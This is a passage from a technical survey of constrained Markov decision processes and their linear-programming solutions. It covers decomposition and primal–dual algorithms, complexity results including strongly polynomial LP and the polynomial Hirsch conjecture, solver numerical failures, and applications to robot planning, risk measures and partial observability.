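Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition finds the mixture exactly. It uses the previous section's program, which assigns weights to deterministic policies, but starts with only a few policies. Suppose it starts with "always wait" and "always fast". The best mixture gives each a weight of 1/2 and earns 1, and the dual of this small program gives a price of 3. At that price both policies are worth 0 and "always slow" is worth 2/3, so the method adds it. The best mixture is now half slow and half fast, with a reward of 4/3 and a price of 2.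 No policy is worth more than 2/3 at this price, so the method stops. Each round solves one ordinary MDP and one linear program with K + 1 rows.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the Lagrange multipliers gradually. A primal–dual method alternates between improving the policy under the current multipliers and raising the multiplier of any cost that exceeds its budget. Suppose the robot's multiplier starts at 0, and in each round the method finds the best policy, then adds 0.9 times the excess risk to the multiplier. Driving fast exceeds the budget by 1/3, so the multiplier rises in steps of 0.3 until it reaches 2.1. The robot then drives slowly and uses none of the budget, so the multiplier falls back to 1.8, where driving fast is best again. From then on, the policy alternates between always fast and always slow. Averaged over many rounds, the reward and risk approach those of the optimal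 policy, but neither of the two policies achieves them.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard guarantees for primal–dual methods apply to a mixture that draws one of the successive policies at random. Using the mixture requires storing all of these policies, and the one drawn may violate the constraints badly. Practitioners therefore deploy the last policy, which the guarantees do not cover. For small models, one can instead average the successive tables of visits and recover a single stationary policy from the average, but a large neural-network policy comes with no such table.

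An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if its final policy approaches the optimum. Earlier methods achieved this by adding regularising terms for both the policy and the prices. Lu and colleagues instead use the augmented Lagrangian, a classical method that squares the constraint violation. For one cost budget d, and leaving out a constant, the policy maximises

reward − (β/2) max(risk − d + λ/β, 0)²,

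where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 12 and an initial price of 0, the robot's best response is q = 3/4. The method then raises the price by β/2 times the excess risk, to 1. The next two rounds give q = 5/8 and q = 9/16, with prices of 3/2 and 7/4. The distance from q = 1/2 halves each time, and there is no oscillation because the squared term breaks the tie between slow and fast.

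The drawback is that each round is no longer an ordinary MDP, because the square of an expected total is not a sum over steps. The effective reward for an action therefore depends on the policy. Lu and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² rounds suffice for a final policy whose reward and constraints are both within ε, if each round is solved accurately enough. Including the work inside the rounds, the bound is of order 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations, or a million for ε = 0.1 before constant factors. For the proof, they rewrite the problem in terms of occupancy measures, which make each round concave, but the algorithm never computes these measures. On simulated robot-control tasks, the method performed about as well as two heavily engineered baselines, PPO-Lag and CPO.

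Another way to avoid the tie is to look for the optimal corner directly. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, do this for an agent that does not know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities but can sample any state and action. Randomised policies can be arbitrarily close to the optimal one, so the gap between the best policy and the second best is zero, but the gap between the best corner and the others is positive. Their algorithm first identifies which variables are positive at one optimal corner and which constraints are tight there. It then only has to solve a system of linear equations, which it updates with each new sample and the remaining budget.

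The number of samples then grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for worst-case methods. But it grows much faster with the number of states. Jiang and Ye's bound for problems without budgets scales as |S|⁴, compared with |S| for the best worst-case bound. With 20 states and γ = 0.9, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below about 1/80,000, even if we ignore logarithms and assume a large gap between corners. The result is more useful for understanding the role of corners than for working with small data sets.

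### How the running time grows

The standard alternatives to linear programming for an MDP without budgets are two dynamic-programming algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration. Value iteration starts with a guess for v and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 1,375 rounds are enough to reduce it by a factor of a million. Policy iteration computes the values of the current policy, switches every state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. The simplex method works similarly on the same MDP, but it switches the action in one state at a time.

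*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) summarizes what was known at the time. For a fixed discount factor γ, value iteration and policy iteration both run in polynomial time, but the number of rounds of value iteration can grow like 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm. A variant of policy iteration that improves one state at a time can take exponentially many steps. Linear programming was the only method known to run in polynomial time for all discount factors, but the paper describes the LP algorithms with this guarantee as impractical for most MDPs. Solving MDPs is also P-complete, so parallel computers probably cannot speed it up dramatically in the worst case.

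No strongly polynomial algorithm was known at the time. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain the distinction. A polynomial-time algorithm may take more arithmetic operations when the input numbers have more digits. For a strongly polynomial one, the number of operations and comparisons depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Yinyu Ye found such an algorithm for MDPs with a fixed discount factor in 2005, using an interior-point method. In 2011, Ye showed that the ordinary simplex method and policy iteration are strongly polynomial in this sense too. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) quotes the bound on the number of iterations as

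|S|² |A| / (1 − γ) × log( |S| / (1 − γ) ), up to a constant.

With 20 states and two actions, this is about 42,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 98 million at γ = 0.9999. Zhong and Ye report that when the discount factor is part of the input, the simplex method remains strongly polynomial for MDPs with deterministic moves, but policy iteration can need exponentially many iterations.

Ye's bounds do not apply to linear programs with budgets. The 2011 proof gives every state a starting weight of 1, so at each corner the visits to a state's chosen action lie between 1 and |S|/(1 − γ). The lower limit keeps the simplex method from making tiny improvements for long. A budget removes that limit. For example, if the robot's risk budget were a billionth, the optimal x(corridor, fast) would also be a billionth.

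CMDPs with many budgets are as general as linear programs. In a CMDP with a single state and n actions that all return to it, the only flow constraint is that the n visits sum to 1/(1 − γ), and the budgets can be any linear inequalities. To find a nonnegative solution x to a system of equations Ax = b, we can add one more action with visits t, write each equation in Ax = bt as a pair of budgets, and maximise t. The system has such a solution exactly when the maximum is positive, and x/t is then one. Optimising a linear program amounts to solving such a system for the program and its dual together, so a strongly polynomial algorithm for all CMDPs would give one for all linear programs.

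Some special cases had been settled. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two non-zero …*, solve any linear program in strongly polynomial time if every variable, or every constraint, has at most two nonzero coefficients. This covers deterministic MDPs with any discount factor, because each variable x(s, a) appears only in the equations for state s and the state that action a leads to. The robot's program has this form without its budget, but the budget constraint gives x(corridor, fast) a third nonzero coefficient.

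### The results of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The algorithm solves the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of open problems in mathematics. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists both results, along with a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the linear programming algorithm is deterministic and that the proof assistant Lean has checked key claims in the papers on both results.

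For CMDPs, this means that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and budgets alone. A discount factor of 0.999999 or a risk budget of a billionth does not increase this bound. The same now holds for ordinary MDPs with random moves when the discount factor is part of the input, a case that Ye's bounds had left open.

The theorem itself should not be expected to make the programs faster to solve. It removes the length of the numbers from the bound, but most solvers already fix that length at about 16 significant digits. It does not make any program smaller either, so a CMDP that needs a copy of every state for every possible total cost is as large as before. Finding the best deterministic policy is also still NP-hard.

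The other result concerns how far apart the corners of a polyhedron can be. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether, in a polyhedron with n flat sides in d dimensions, one can walk from any corner to any other along at most n − d edges. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture allowed the limit to be any fixed polynomial in n and d. OpenAI's construction gives polyhedra that exceed any such limit, even if each step may cross a face of low dimension. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that therefore no simplex method that moves along edges from one exact corner to the next can run in polynomial time on all linear programs.

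In February 2026, Natura proved in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* that a strongly polynomial number of steps always suffices if the steps can cross the interior along certain directions, called circuits. The proof did not include an algorithm for finding such a short route.

The feasible region of an MDP without budgets never has distant corners. If every state has a positive starting weight, each corner is a deterministic policy, and changing the action in one state moves along one edge, so any corner can be reached from any other in at most |S| steps. The simplex method may not find a short path, as the exponential examples for improving the policy one state at a time show. But with enough budgets, even a single-state CMDP can have any bounded polyhedron as its feasible region, including OpenAI's.

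These examples will not slow planners in practice. According to Huiberts, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, so no computer could store the corresponding CMDP. Practical simplex codes also slightly perturb the bounds or the objective, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with perturbed bounds runs in polynomial time.

### Solvers, memory and speed

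General LP solvers usually offer simplex and interior-point algorithms. Simplex returns a corner, so the policy has at most K more actions than a deterministic one. Interior-point algorithms approach the optimum from inside the feasible region. If there are many optimal solutions, they tend to finish in the middle of the optimal set, where the policy randomises in more states than necessary, unless a final "crossover" step moves to a corner. First-order solvers, such as Google's PDLP, alternate between small updates to the visits and to the dual variables. They only need to multiply by the constraint matrix, which saves memory, but they can be slow to reach high accuracy.

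For a CMDP with a million states, ten actions per state, five possible next states per action and one budget, the linear program has ten million variables and about a million rows. Each variable appears in the equation for its own state, in up to five others and perhaps in the budget constraint, so the constraint matrix has about 70 million nonzero entries and takes up 840 megabytes at 12 bytes per entry. An interior-point solver must also factorise a matrix with a row and a column for every constraint. If that matrix had no zero entries, it would need 8 terabytes. Sparse models usually need far less, but the amount depends on which states lead to which.

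Value iteration stores the 50 million transition probabilities and little more than one additional number per state, which takes 8 megabytes. At γ = 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of a million takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, or about a minute at a billion per second. Value iteration cannot handle the budget, but it can solve the MDPs inside a decomposition or primal–dual method, where a penalty on the constrained cost replaces the budget.

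Developers of probabilistic model checkers, which mostly work without discounting, have long preferred value iteration. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes linear programming as slow in practice and unable to scale to larger MDPs. It also says that in tools such as PRISM, value iteration performs much better than linear programming at computing the probability of reaching a target. Worst-case theory alone would suggest the opposite, because both value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time without discounting.

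*The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares value iteration, policy iteration and ten LP solvers in two independent model checkers, Storm and mcsta, to test whether the field had favored the wrong algorithms. It concludes that value iteration, or an "optimistic" version that guesses an upper bound and then verifies it, is a sensible default, but that other methods are better for some models. Gurobi was the fastest LP solver, and HiGHS was the fastest open-source one. None of the tests included a budget, so they measure only how fast the underlying MDP can be solved.

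Model checkers are fast partly because they simplify the model first. For example, they split it into groups of states that can reach one another and solve the groups in reverse order, so that each group can use the values of the groups after it. A budget prevents this, because whatever one group uses leaves less for the others. Once the budget's Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the groups can be solved one at a time again, which is another reason to solve large CMDPs by searching over the multipliers.

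### When solvers return wrong answers

Hartmanns and colleagues also built a small MDP that every ordinary floating-point LP solver they tried gets wrong. It has a start state and two chains of n states, one ending in a win and the other in a loss. The player can move one step along the chain, which sends them back to the start half the time, or jump to the end of either chain with equal probability. The best policy wins with probability 2/3, but for large enough n the solvers return about 1/2.

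The reason is that the wrong answer almost satisfies the constraints. If we set the value of the start to 1/2 and compute the other values from it, only the start's own inequality fails, and by just 2^−(n+1). Solvers accept violations below a set tolerance, so the wrong answer should pass as soon as this number falls below the tolerance. The results that Hartmanns and colleagues report for Gurobi and HiGHS match this exactly:

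| Tolerance | Largest n solved correctly | Violation at that n | Violation at n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ (Gurobi's default) | 18 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ (HiGHS's default) | 22 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 28 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At its default setting, Gurobi fails on a model with only 39 states. Storm's exact arithmetic gives the correct answer but takes longer. Policy iteration with floating-point numbers fails from n = 21, and simple value iteration already gives a wrong answer at n = 20.

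Discounting limits the effect of solver errors but does not eliminate it. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) warns that a small error in the linear program can cause an arbitrarily large error in the policy. For occupancy measures, the argument used earlier to recover a policy from its visits also bounds the effect. If the flow equations are off by δ in total, the policy's true visits differ from the solver's x by at most δ/(1 − γ). With 20,000 states, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ per equation and γ = 0.999, that is up to 20 visits out of 1,000. The solver's x can therefore satisfy a budget that the recovered policy exceeds. Evaluating the recovered policy separately reveals the violation and only requires solving a system of linear equations.

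### Programs too large to write down

If the model is too large to store, a planner can generate only the part it needs. Felipe Trevizan and colleagues introduced i-dual in 2016 for constrained shortest-path problems, in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost while keeping other expected costs within bounds. The algorithm starts with a linear program for the initial state and its neighbours. It treats unexplored states as temporary goals, each with an optimistic estimate of the remaining costs. After solving the program, it explores the temporary goals that the solution visits, adds their actions and solves again. It stops when the solution visits no temporary goals. That solution is optimal for the whole problem because the estimates for the unexplored states are optimistic, so exploring them could not lead to a better one.

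Suppose the robot's dock had a second exit, to a warehouse with 10,000 states, and an optimistic estimate put the reward from the warehouse entrance at 1 with no risk. After discounting, taking that exit would be worth at most 1/2 at the dock. With a penalty of 2 per unit of risk, the dock is worth 2/3 without the exit, so the optimal solution never uses it. The algorithm finishes with five variables and never generates the warehouse's interior. If the estimate were 2, the algorithm would have to start exploring the warehouse, so the amount of work saved depends on how good the estimates are.

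Approximate linear programming keeps all the states but uses fewer unknowns. It approximates v(s) by a weighted sum of a few basis functions, such as the distance to the goal or the remaining battery charge, and solves the dual program for the weights and the multipliers on the CMDP's constraints. A model with a million states might then have 50 weights. The dual still has one inequality for every state and action, so planners sample the inequalities or add only those that the current solution violates.

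If all the inequalities hold, the result is an upper bound on the best reward, even with poor basis functions. Suppose we use only one basis function, a constant, so that v(dock) = v(corridor) = w. The inequality for slow drives requires w ≥ 1 + w/2, so w is at least 2. The minimum of w + λ/3 is 8/3, at w = 2 and λ = 2, which is twice the true optimum. In terms of visits, the approximation merges the two flow equations into one, so the robot can stay in the corridor without ever visiting the dock.

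Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy proved an error bound in 2003 for MDPs without budgets. If the basis functions include a constant, the approximation's average error, weighted by the program's state weights, is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest maximum error over all states that any combination of basis functions can achieve. At a fixed price of 2, the robot's true values are 2/3 and 4/3, so the best constant is 1, with an error of 1/3. The bound is four times that, and the approximation's error at the dock, 2 − 2/3 = 4/3, reaches it. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 200, so the bound is useful only if the basis functions fit the true values very closely.

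## How have planners and robots used these linear programs?

A rover may have room for a camera or a gripper but not both, and it must choose before it knows what it will meet. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, describe a circular problem: the value of a camera depends on the rover's plan, but the rover cannot plan until it knows what it will carry. A mixed-integer program can optimize the equipment and the plan together.

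### Choosing equipment and a plan together

A limit on equipment is not linear in the visits x(s, a). A camera weighs the same whether the rover uses it once or a hundred times, so its full weight counts as soon as the policy has any chance of using it. Dolgov and Durfee therefore give each resource o a binary variable Δ(o), which is 1 if the agent carries o, and require that

the total of x(s, a) over all actions that need o ≤ M Δ(o) for every resource o,

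Σ_o weight(o) Δ(o) ≤ capacity.

The constant M works as in the program for deterministic policies, but this program has only one binary variable per resource. Once the equipment is fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so the agent does not need to randomise. Choosing the equipment is the hard part, because it includes the knapsack problem.

The same program can divide scarce resources among several agents if the agents affect one another only by competing for those resources. Each agent has its own flow constraints, and the only link between agents is a limit on how many can hold each resource. A conventional allocation method would first ask every agent to value each possible bundle, because the value of one resource can depend on having another (a mechanic is worth little to a delivery firm with no truck). With 100 resources there are 2¹⁰⁰ bundles, or about 10³⁰, and valuing each one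 means solving an MDP. The combined program needs 100 binary variables per agent. Dolgov and Durfee report that it finds optimal solutions to problems with up to 2¹⁰⁰ bundles in minutes.

If the agents are selfish, they can submit their MDPs as bids in an auction. The auctioneer solves the combined program and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others, which removes the incentive for agents to misreport their MDPs. The main restriction is that agents receive their resources only once, before they start.

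### Changing equipment during a mission

*Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Wu and Durfee, 2014) lets an agent swap resources partway through a mission. In its example, the agent moves at random among five states until it reaches a sixth, which gives a reward of 200 and ends the mission. Each of the five states has one special action, which needs its own tool and changes where the agent is likely to go next. In the first state, for instance, the special action gives the agent a 10% chance, rather than 80%, of landing in a state with a penalty of 20.

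With all five tools, the agent's expected reward is 174.65. If it can carry only one tool for the whole mission, it should take the one for state 5, and its expected reward drops to 65.02. In the other four states it can only wait for a random transition to move it on, and it takes about 18 steps on average to finish.

Swapping tools recovers much of this loss:

| States where the agent can swap tools | Expected reward | Share of the loss recovered |
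|---|---|---|
| None | 65.02 | 0% |
| 3 and 4, fixed in advance | 113.65 | 44% |
| 5, chosen by the program | 152.55 | 80% |
| 3 and 5, chosen by the program | 173.80 | 99% |

One well-chosen swap point is better than two badly placed ones. In the table, the first swap point adds 87.53, the second adds 21.25, and a third would add the remaining 0.85. When Wu and Durfee penalize the agent for each swap point it creates, it creates another only if the gain exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 50, it creates one and is left with 102.55.

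To find the swap points, the program uses a separate table of visits for each phase of the mission. Within a phase, arrivals and departures must balance in every ordinary state. At a swap point, the mission can move from one phase to another, so arrivals and departures only need to balance when summed over all phases. Binary variables mark the swap points and the tools carried in each phase, so solving one program gives the swap points, the tools and the policy.

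If the swap points are known in advance, a planner can solve the phases separately, using the value of each swap point as the reward for reaching it. This is faster, but it does not work if a constraint covers several phases, such as a limit on total visits to one state.

Wu and Durfee tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that had to reach and complete one of several tasks on an 8 × 8 grid. There were nine kinds of tool, and the rover could carry three. With the right tool for its location, a move succeeded 95% of the time. Without it, the move succeeded 40% of the time and put the rover out of action 20% of the time. Four extra supply stations at random locations raised the average reward by about 40%, and choosing the best locations for them raised it by another 46%. The averages come from 20 random maps per setting, and the rover had perfect information about each map.

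A planner could instead add the tools to the state, but choosing up to three of nine tools gives 130 possible loads, each of which needs its own copy of the grid. The mixed-integer program was considerably faster. Its running time first rose with the number of stations and then fell, probably because many placements are equally good when there are many stations.

### Sending robots against a deadline

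*Trading Safety Versus Performance* (Chow, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) studies a swarm of robots that starts at one point in a building and must get at least one robot to each of several targets. At every junction, a robot chooses where to go next and how long to take. The faster it travels, the more likely it is to break down. The program maximises a robot's probability of arriving, subject to a limit on its expected travel time. Both the probability and the expected time are linear in the visits.

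Trips may also take longer than planned. The program assumes that an adversary can lengthen each trip by up to a fixed amount, within a limit on the total delay, and the travel-time limit must hold in the worst case. For a fixed table of visits, finding the adversary's best choice is itself a linear program. Replacing that program with its dual turns the worst case into linear constraints. A model with N state-action pairs then has 2N + 1 variables, roughly twice as many as without protection against delays.

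Chow and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs for each of three deadlines on a floor plan from a public collection, with delays of up to 50% on every trip:

| Deadline | Successful runs | Mean duration, all runs | Mean duration, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 54% | 115 | 200 |
| 237 | 74% | 159 | 200 |
| 299 | 91% | 200 | 208 |

The mean over all runs is about two thirds of the deadline in each row. The program allows for every trip taking 50% longer than planned, but the simulated trips apparently took only the planned time.

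In the first row, every successful run took 200, so no robot reached the target by the deadline of 175. The limit still held because it applies to the mean over all runs, and a run's time stops counting when the robot breaks down. The figures imply that failed runs lasted only about 18 on average, which pulled the mean down to 115. Schmid and colleagues object to this loophole. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and reply that it shrinks when success is likely, as the last row confirms. A planner with a tight deadline should count only the time of successful runs.

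The planner also decides how many of the swarm's robots to send to each target. The robots do not communicate once they have left. If each robot fails with probability 0.46, at least one of three succeeds with probability 0.90. With a deadline of 175, random assignment needed 118 robots for an 80% chance of covering all targets, while an optimised assignment needed 69.

These numbers depend on the assumption that robots fail independently and never get in each other's way, which is doubtful with 69 robots in the same corridors. The program also limits each robot's expected time separately, but the task lasts until the last robot stops, and the slowest of 69 will usually take longer than the average one.

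### Model checking and trade-off curves

Researchers in formal verification arrived at the same linear program while studying a different question. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008, first presented in 2007), Kousha Etessami and colleagues ask whether a single policy for an MDP can meet several temporal-logic requirements, each with its own required probability. In the product of the MDP and the requirements' automata, each probability is linear in the visits, so such a policy exists if a set of linear constraints has a solution. Checking this takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, and the policy may need both memory and randomness.

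Optimizing one of the requirements while keeping the others as constraints gives a CMDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes such queries and lists robot task allocation, battery charging and spacecraft reconfiguration among the applications of MDP model checking.

Often a planner who does not know the right threshold wants to see the whole trade-off, which the Pareto curve shows. The curve contains every combination of objective values in which no objective can improve without making another worse. For the dock-and-corridor robot, it is the straight line from a reward of 2/3 at no risk to a reward of 2 at a risk of 2/3.

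The simplest way to trace such a curve is to solve the linear program for many thresholds. A second way uses weights and needs only ordinary MDPs:

1. Find the two ends of the curve. For the robot, these are "always slow" and "always fast".
2. Draw the line between them and take its slope, here 2, as the price of risk.
3. Solve the MDP with that price. If some policy lies beyond the line, it is a new corner, and the same test applies to the lines on either side of it. If not, the line is part of the curve.

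For the robot, no policy does better at this weight than the policies at the two ends of the curve, so the curve is complete after one test. Weights are a good way to find the curve's corners, which the planner can then mix, though they are a poor way to choose a policy directly. In large models, the curve can have exponentially many corners, so algorithms stop once the remaining gap is small enough.

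### Two tasks that compete

In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (August 2026) worked out a case in which the robot keeps going after it completes one of its two tasks. It should complete one task with the highest possible probability and the other with at least a given probability τ. Both are tasks that a run can complete in finite time, such as "visit A, then B".

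A small example shows why memory and randomness both matter. The robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. In room 1, it can attempt the required task any number of times, with a 10% chance of success each time, or do the optional task, after which it can never leave. A robot that remembers whether it has completed the required task can do both. In room 2, it can do only one of them. If the required task must succeed with probability 0.9, the robot should choose the optional task in room 2 with probability 0.2. It then completes the optional task with probability 0.6 overall, compared with at most 0.5 without randomising.

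The usual proof that a stationary policy is enough requires discounting or a process that ends, and neither applies here. Xuan and Wang therefore count visits only until the robot completes its first task. From then on, the robot should maximise its chance of completing the other task, which is an ordinary MDP. They solve that MDP first and use its optimal value in the linear program as the reward for finishing the first task. The final policy switches at most once, from a mixed policy to the best policy for whichever task is left.

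They tested this on a simulated 4 × 5 grid with barriers that trap the robot. The robot should visit A and then B, and must visit C with probability at least τ. The automata for the two tasks have three and two states, so their product with the grid has 120 states and at most 480 state-action pairs. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds to solve, and a sweep over 65 values of τ took 0.13 seconds.

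No policy reaches C with probability above 0.64, and below about 0.21 the constraint has no effect. In between, the robot randomises only in the cell marked A, as expected from the counting argument for a single constraint. Its actions elsewhere are the same for every τ. The trade-off curve should therefore be a straight line, and two solutions would have been enough to draw it.

### Robots outside simulation

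The best evidence of practical use comes from service robots. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a long-term project with mobile robots in everyday settings such as offices and care homes. The robots' control software repeatedly ran multi-objective model checking as their map of the building changed. The survey also mentions a planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks.

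*Probabilistic Planning with Formal Performance Guarantees for Mobile Service Robots* (Bruno Lacerda and colleagues, 2019) gives more detail on one such system, which ran for long periods on a robot in an office. The model is a map of locations. For each connection, it includes the probability of getting through and the expected travel time, both of which depend on the time of day. A closed door may make a task impossible, so the planner first maximises the probability of finishing the task, then maximises the progress made if the robot cannot finish, and finally minimises the expected time.

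Strict priorities like these replace the budget. One could reproduce them by solving the flow program three times, adding each optimum as a constraint before the next solve. The planner then needs no threshold, but it cannot trade a slightly lower chance of success for a much faster trip.

Tests on other hardware are harder to find. The acknowledgements of *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (2014) mention tests on ORCA, a platform for miniature race cars at ETH Zürich. That linear program is for reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states and has no separate budget. The deployed systems are therefore better evidence for planning with MDPs and several objectives than for solving CMDPs by linear programming, especially because model checkers often use value iteration instead.

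### Grids that grow too fast

Even two robots on one grid make the linear program very large, because it needs a state for every pair of positions and an action for every pair of moves. Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024) measured this growth in simulations in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*. Each robot had to reach its own goal and avoid an obstacle, and the pair received more reward when they were in different cells.

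| Grid | Joint program: variables | Time | Separate programs: variables in each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 512,000 | 111 s | 4,609 | 2.2 s |
| 6 × 6 | 2,916,000 | 3,094 s | 11,665 | 11 s |
| 8 × 8 | 10,240,000 | 34,181 s | 23,041 | 57 s |

Doubling the side of the grid multiplies the number of position pairs by 16. The runs are also a quarter longer, so the joint program has 20 times as many variables. Solving it for the larger grid, which has 64 cells, took nine and a half hours, about 300 times as long as for the smaller one.

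In the faster method, each robot plans alone. It assumes the other robot completes its own task with at least the required probability but otherwise behaves in the worst way for the shared reward. Linear programming duality turns this worst-case problem into a single linear program, as it does for the swarm's delays. If each robot fails with probability at most 0.1, the probability that either fails is at most 0.2, so the joint guarantee holds without communication.

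On the 8 × 8 grid, the separate policies earned 98.6% of the joint optimum, but this reward is forgiving. The robots earn 2 for every step in different cells and 1 for every step in the same cell, so even a pair that never separated would earn about half the optimum. Tasks that require close coordination, such as carrying an object together, would be a harder test.

For a single robot on a large map, planners usually reduce the size of the linear program with a hierarchy. Seyedshams Feyzabadi and Stefano Carpin proposed hierarchical CMDPs for risk-aware path planning in 2014 and developed them further in 2015. They group states into clusters, solve a small CMDP for moving between clusters, and then plan the movement inside each one. On a 200 × 200 grid with four moves per cell, the full program has 160,000 variables. With clusters of 100 cells and four neighbours per cluster, the top-level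 program has about 1,600.

The small program is less accurate because it uses a single figure for the risk of crossing a cluster, although the true risk depends on where the robot enters. The resulting route may be worse, or may use more or less of the budget than calculated.

*Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (Hong and Williams, 2022) presents an algorithm that gives each lower-level plan a share of the total budget and uses branch and bound to search for a better division. The algorithm finds a feasible plan quickly and keeps improving it, which suits a robot that may have to leave before the search finishes. In an evacuation scenario, it did better than a leading mathematical-programming method.

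Temporal-logic tasks make the problem worse because each one multiplies the number of states again. *Motion Planning with Safety Constraints and High-Level Task Specifications* (2015) uses pruning to shrink the product of a CMDP and a task automaton, and predicts that pruning will matter more when a mission has several tasks with separate probability bounds.

### When the model is wrong

All these programs take the probabilities and costs as given, and a guarantee computed from wrong numbers can fail. The swarm study shows how much protecting against such errors can lower the probability of success. With a deadline of 237 and exact travel times, a robot succeeds with probability 0.985. This falls to 0.823 if the adversary can use 1% of all the delays in the model, and to 0.732 if it can use all of them.

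The drop is steep at the beginning because the model contains possible delays for every connection at every speed, but a robot uses only a few connections on its way to the target. An adversary allowed a small share of the total delays can put them all on that route. Even a 1% allowance therefore assumes that much of the route will be slow, which is more cautious than a planner may think.

The protection covers only travel times. Chow and colleagues treat the probability of a breakdown at each speed as known, and suggest estimating it from experiments by logistic regression. Uncertain transition probabilities would complicate the model considerably, because they affect how often the robot visits each state, while travel times affect only the cost of each visit.

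Another remedy for service robots is to keep measuring. A robot that crosses the same corridor every day soon has good estimates for it and can plan again when they change. This works for blocked doors and slow corridors but not for rare accidents, since a robot that crashes once in 10,000 trips will have almost no data on crashes.

### Bad runs within the budget

A limit on expected cost still allows an occasional run whose cost is far above the limit. An operator with a swarm of cheap robots can accept such runs, but the worst runs matter more for a single expensive rover.

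One remedy is to limit the danger at each step as well as in total. In *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015) give the example of search vehicles in a disaster area, where the probability that a vehicle is in a dangerous region must stay below a bound at every step. They call the problem very hard because it is not convex in the action probabilities.

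In terms of separate visits x_t(s, a) for each step t, however, the limit is simply

Σ_a x_t(s, a) ≤ d(s) for every state s and step t,

which is linear. For a known starting distribution, the ordinary finite-horizon program therefore finds the exact optimum. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe's method is still useful when the start is unknown. It finds a policy that respects the limits from every starting distribution that itself respects them, although it guarantees only a lower bound on the reward.

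Another remedy replaces the expectation with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst half of runs. Suppose we treat the discount factor as a weight. The dock-and-corridor robot's expected risk is then 1/3 under each of these policies, but the worst half of runs differs:

| Policy | Reward | Average risk in the worst half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One toss at the start: always slow or always fast | 4/3 | 2/3 |
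| A toss at every corridor visit | 4/3 | 7/12 |
| Wait once, then always go and drive fast | 1 | 1/3 |

A limit of 1/3 on the worst half would rule out both policies that earn 4/3 and allow the one that earns 1.

*Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) applies coherent risk measures at each step of the process. In simulated path planning, these measures made the robot more robust to uncertainty about its surroundings and to collisions that end the mission, but the problem is usually no longer a linear program. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that its optimisation problem becomes linear when the risk measure is the expectation. Other coherent measures are generally convex but nonlinear functions of the next state's value, so they need different solution methods.

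## What changes when the policy cannot see the full state?

The linear program for a CMDP allows a policy to have different action probabilities in every state. But a robot with poor sensors has to use the same probabilities in any states it cannot tell apart, and this requirement makes the program nonlinear.

The standard model for an agent that cannot see the full state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a set of observations and a probability O(o | s) of receiving observation o in state s. The agent sees only the observations. A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone, so it is a list of probabilities π(a | o).

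### States that look alike

Suppose first that each state always produces the same observation. As before, let y(s) be the total of x(s, a) over all actions, so that x(s, a)/y(s) is the probability of action a in state s. If states s and s′ look alike, these ratios must be equal. Multiplying by both totals gives

x(s, a) y(s′) = x(s′, a) y(s) for every action a.

Each total is a sum of unknowns, so the equation multiplies unknowns by unknowns. The reward, the flow constraints and the budgets stay linear.

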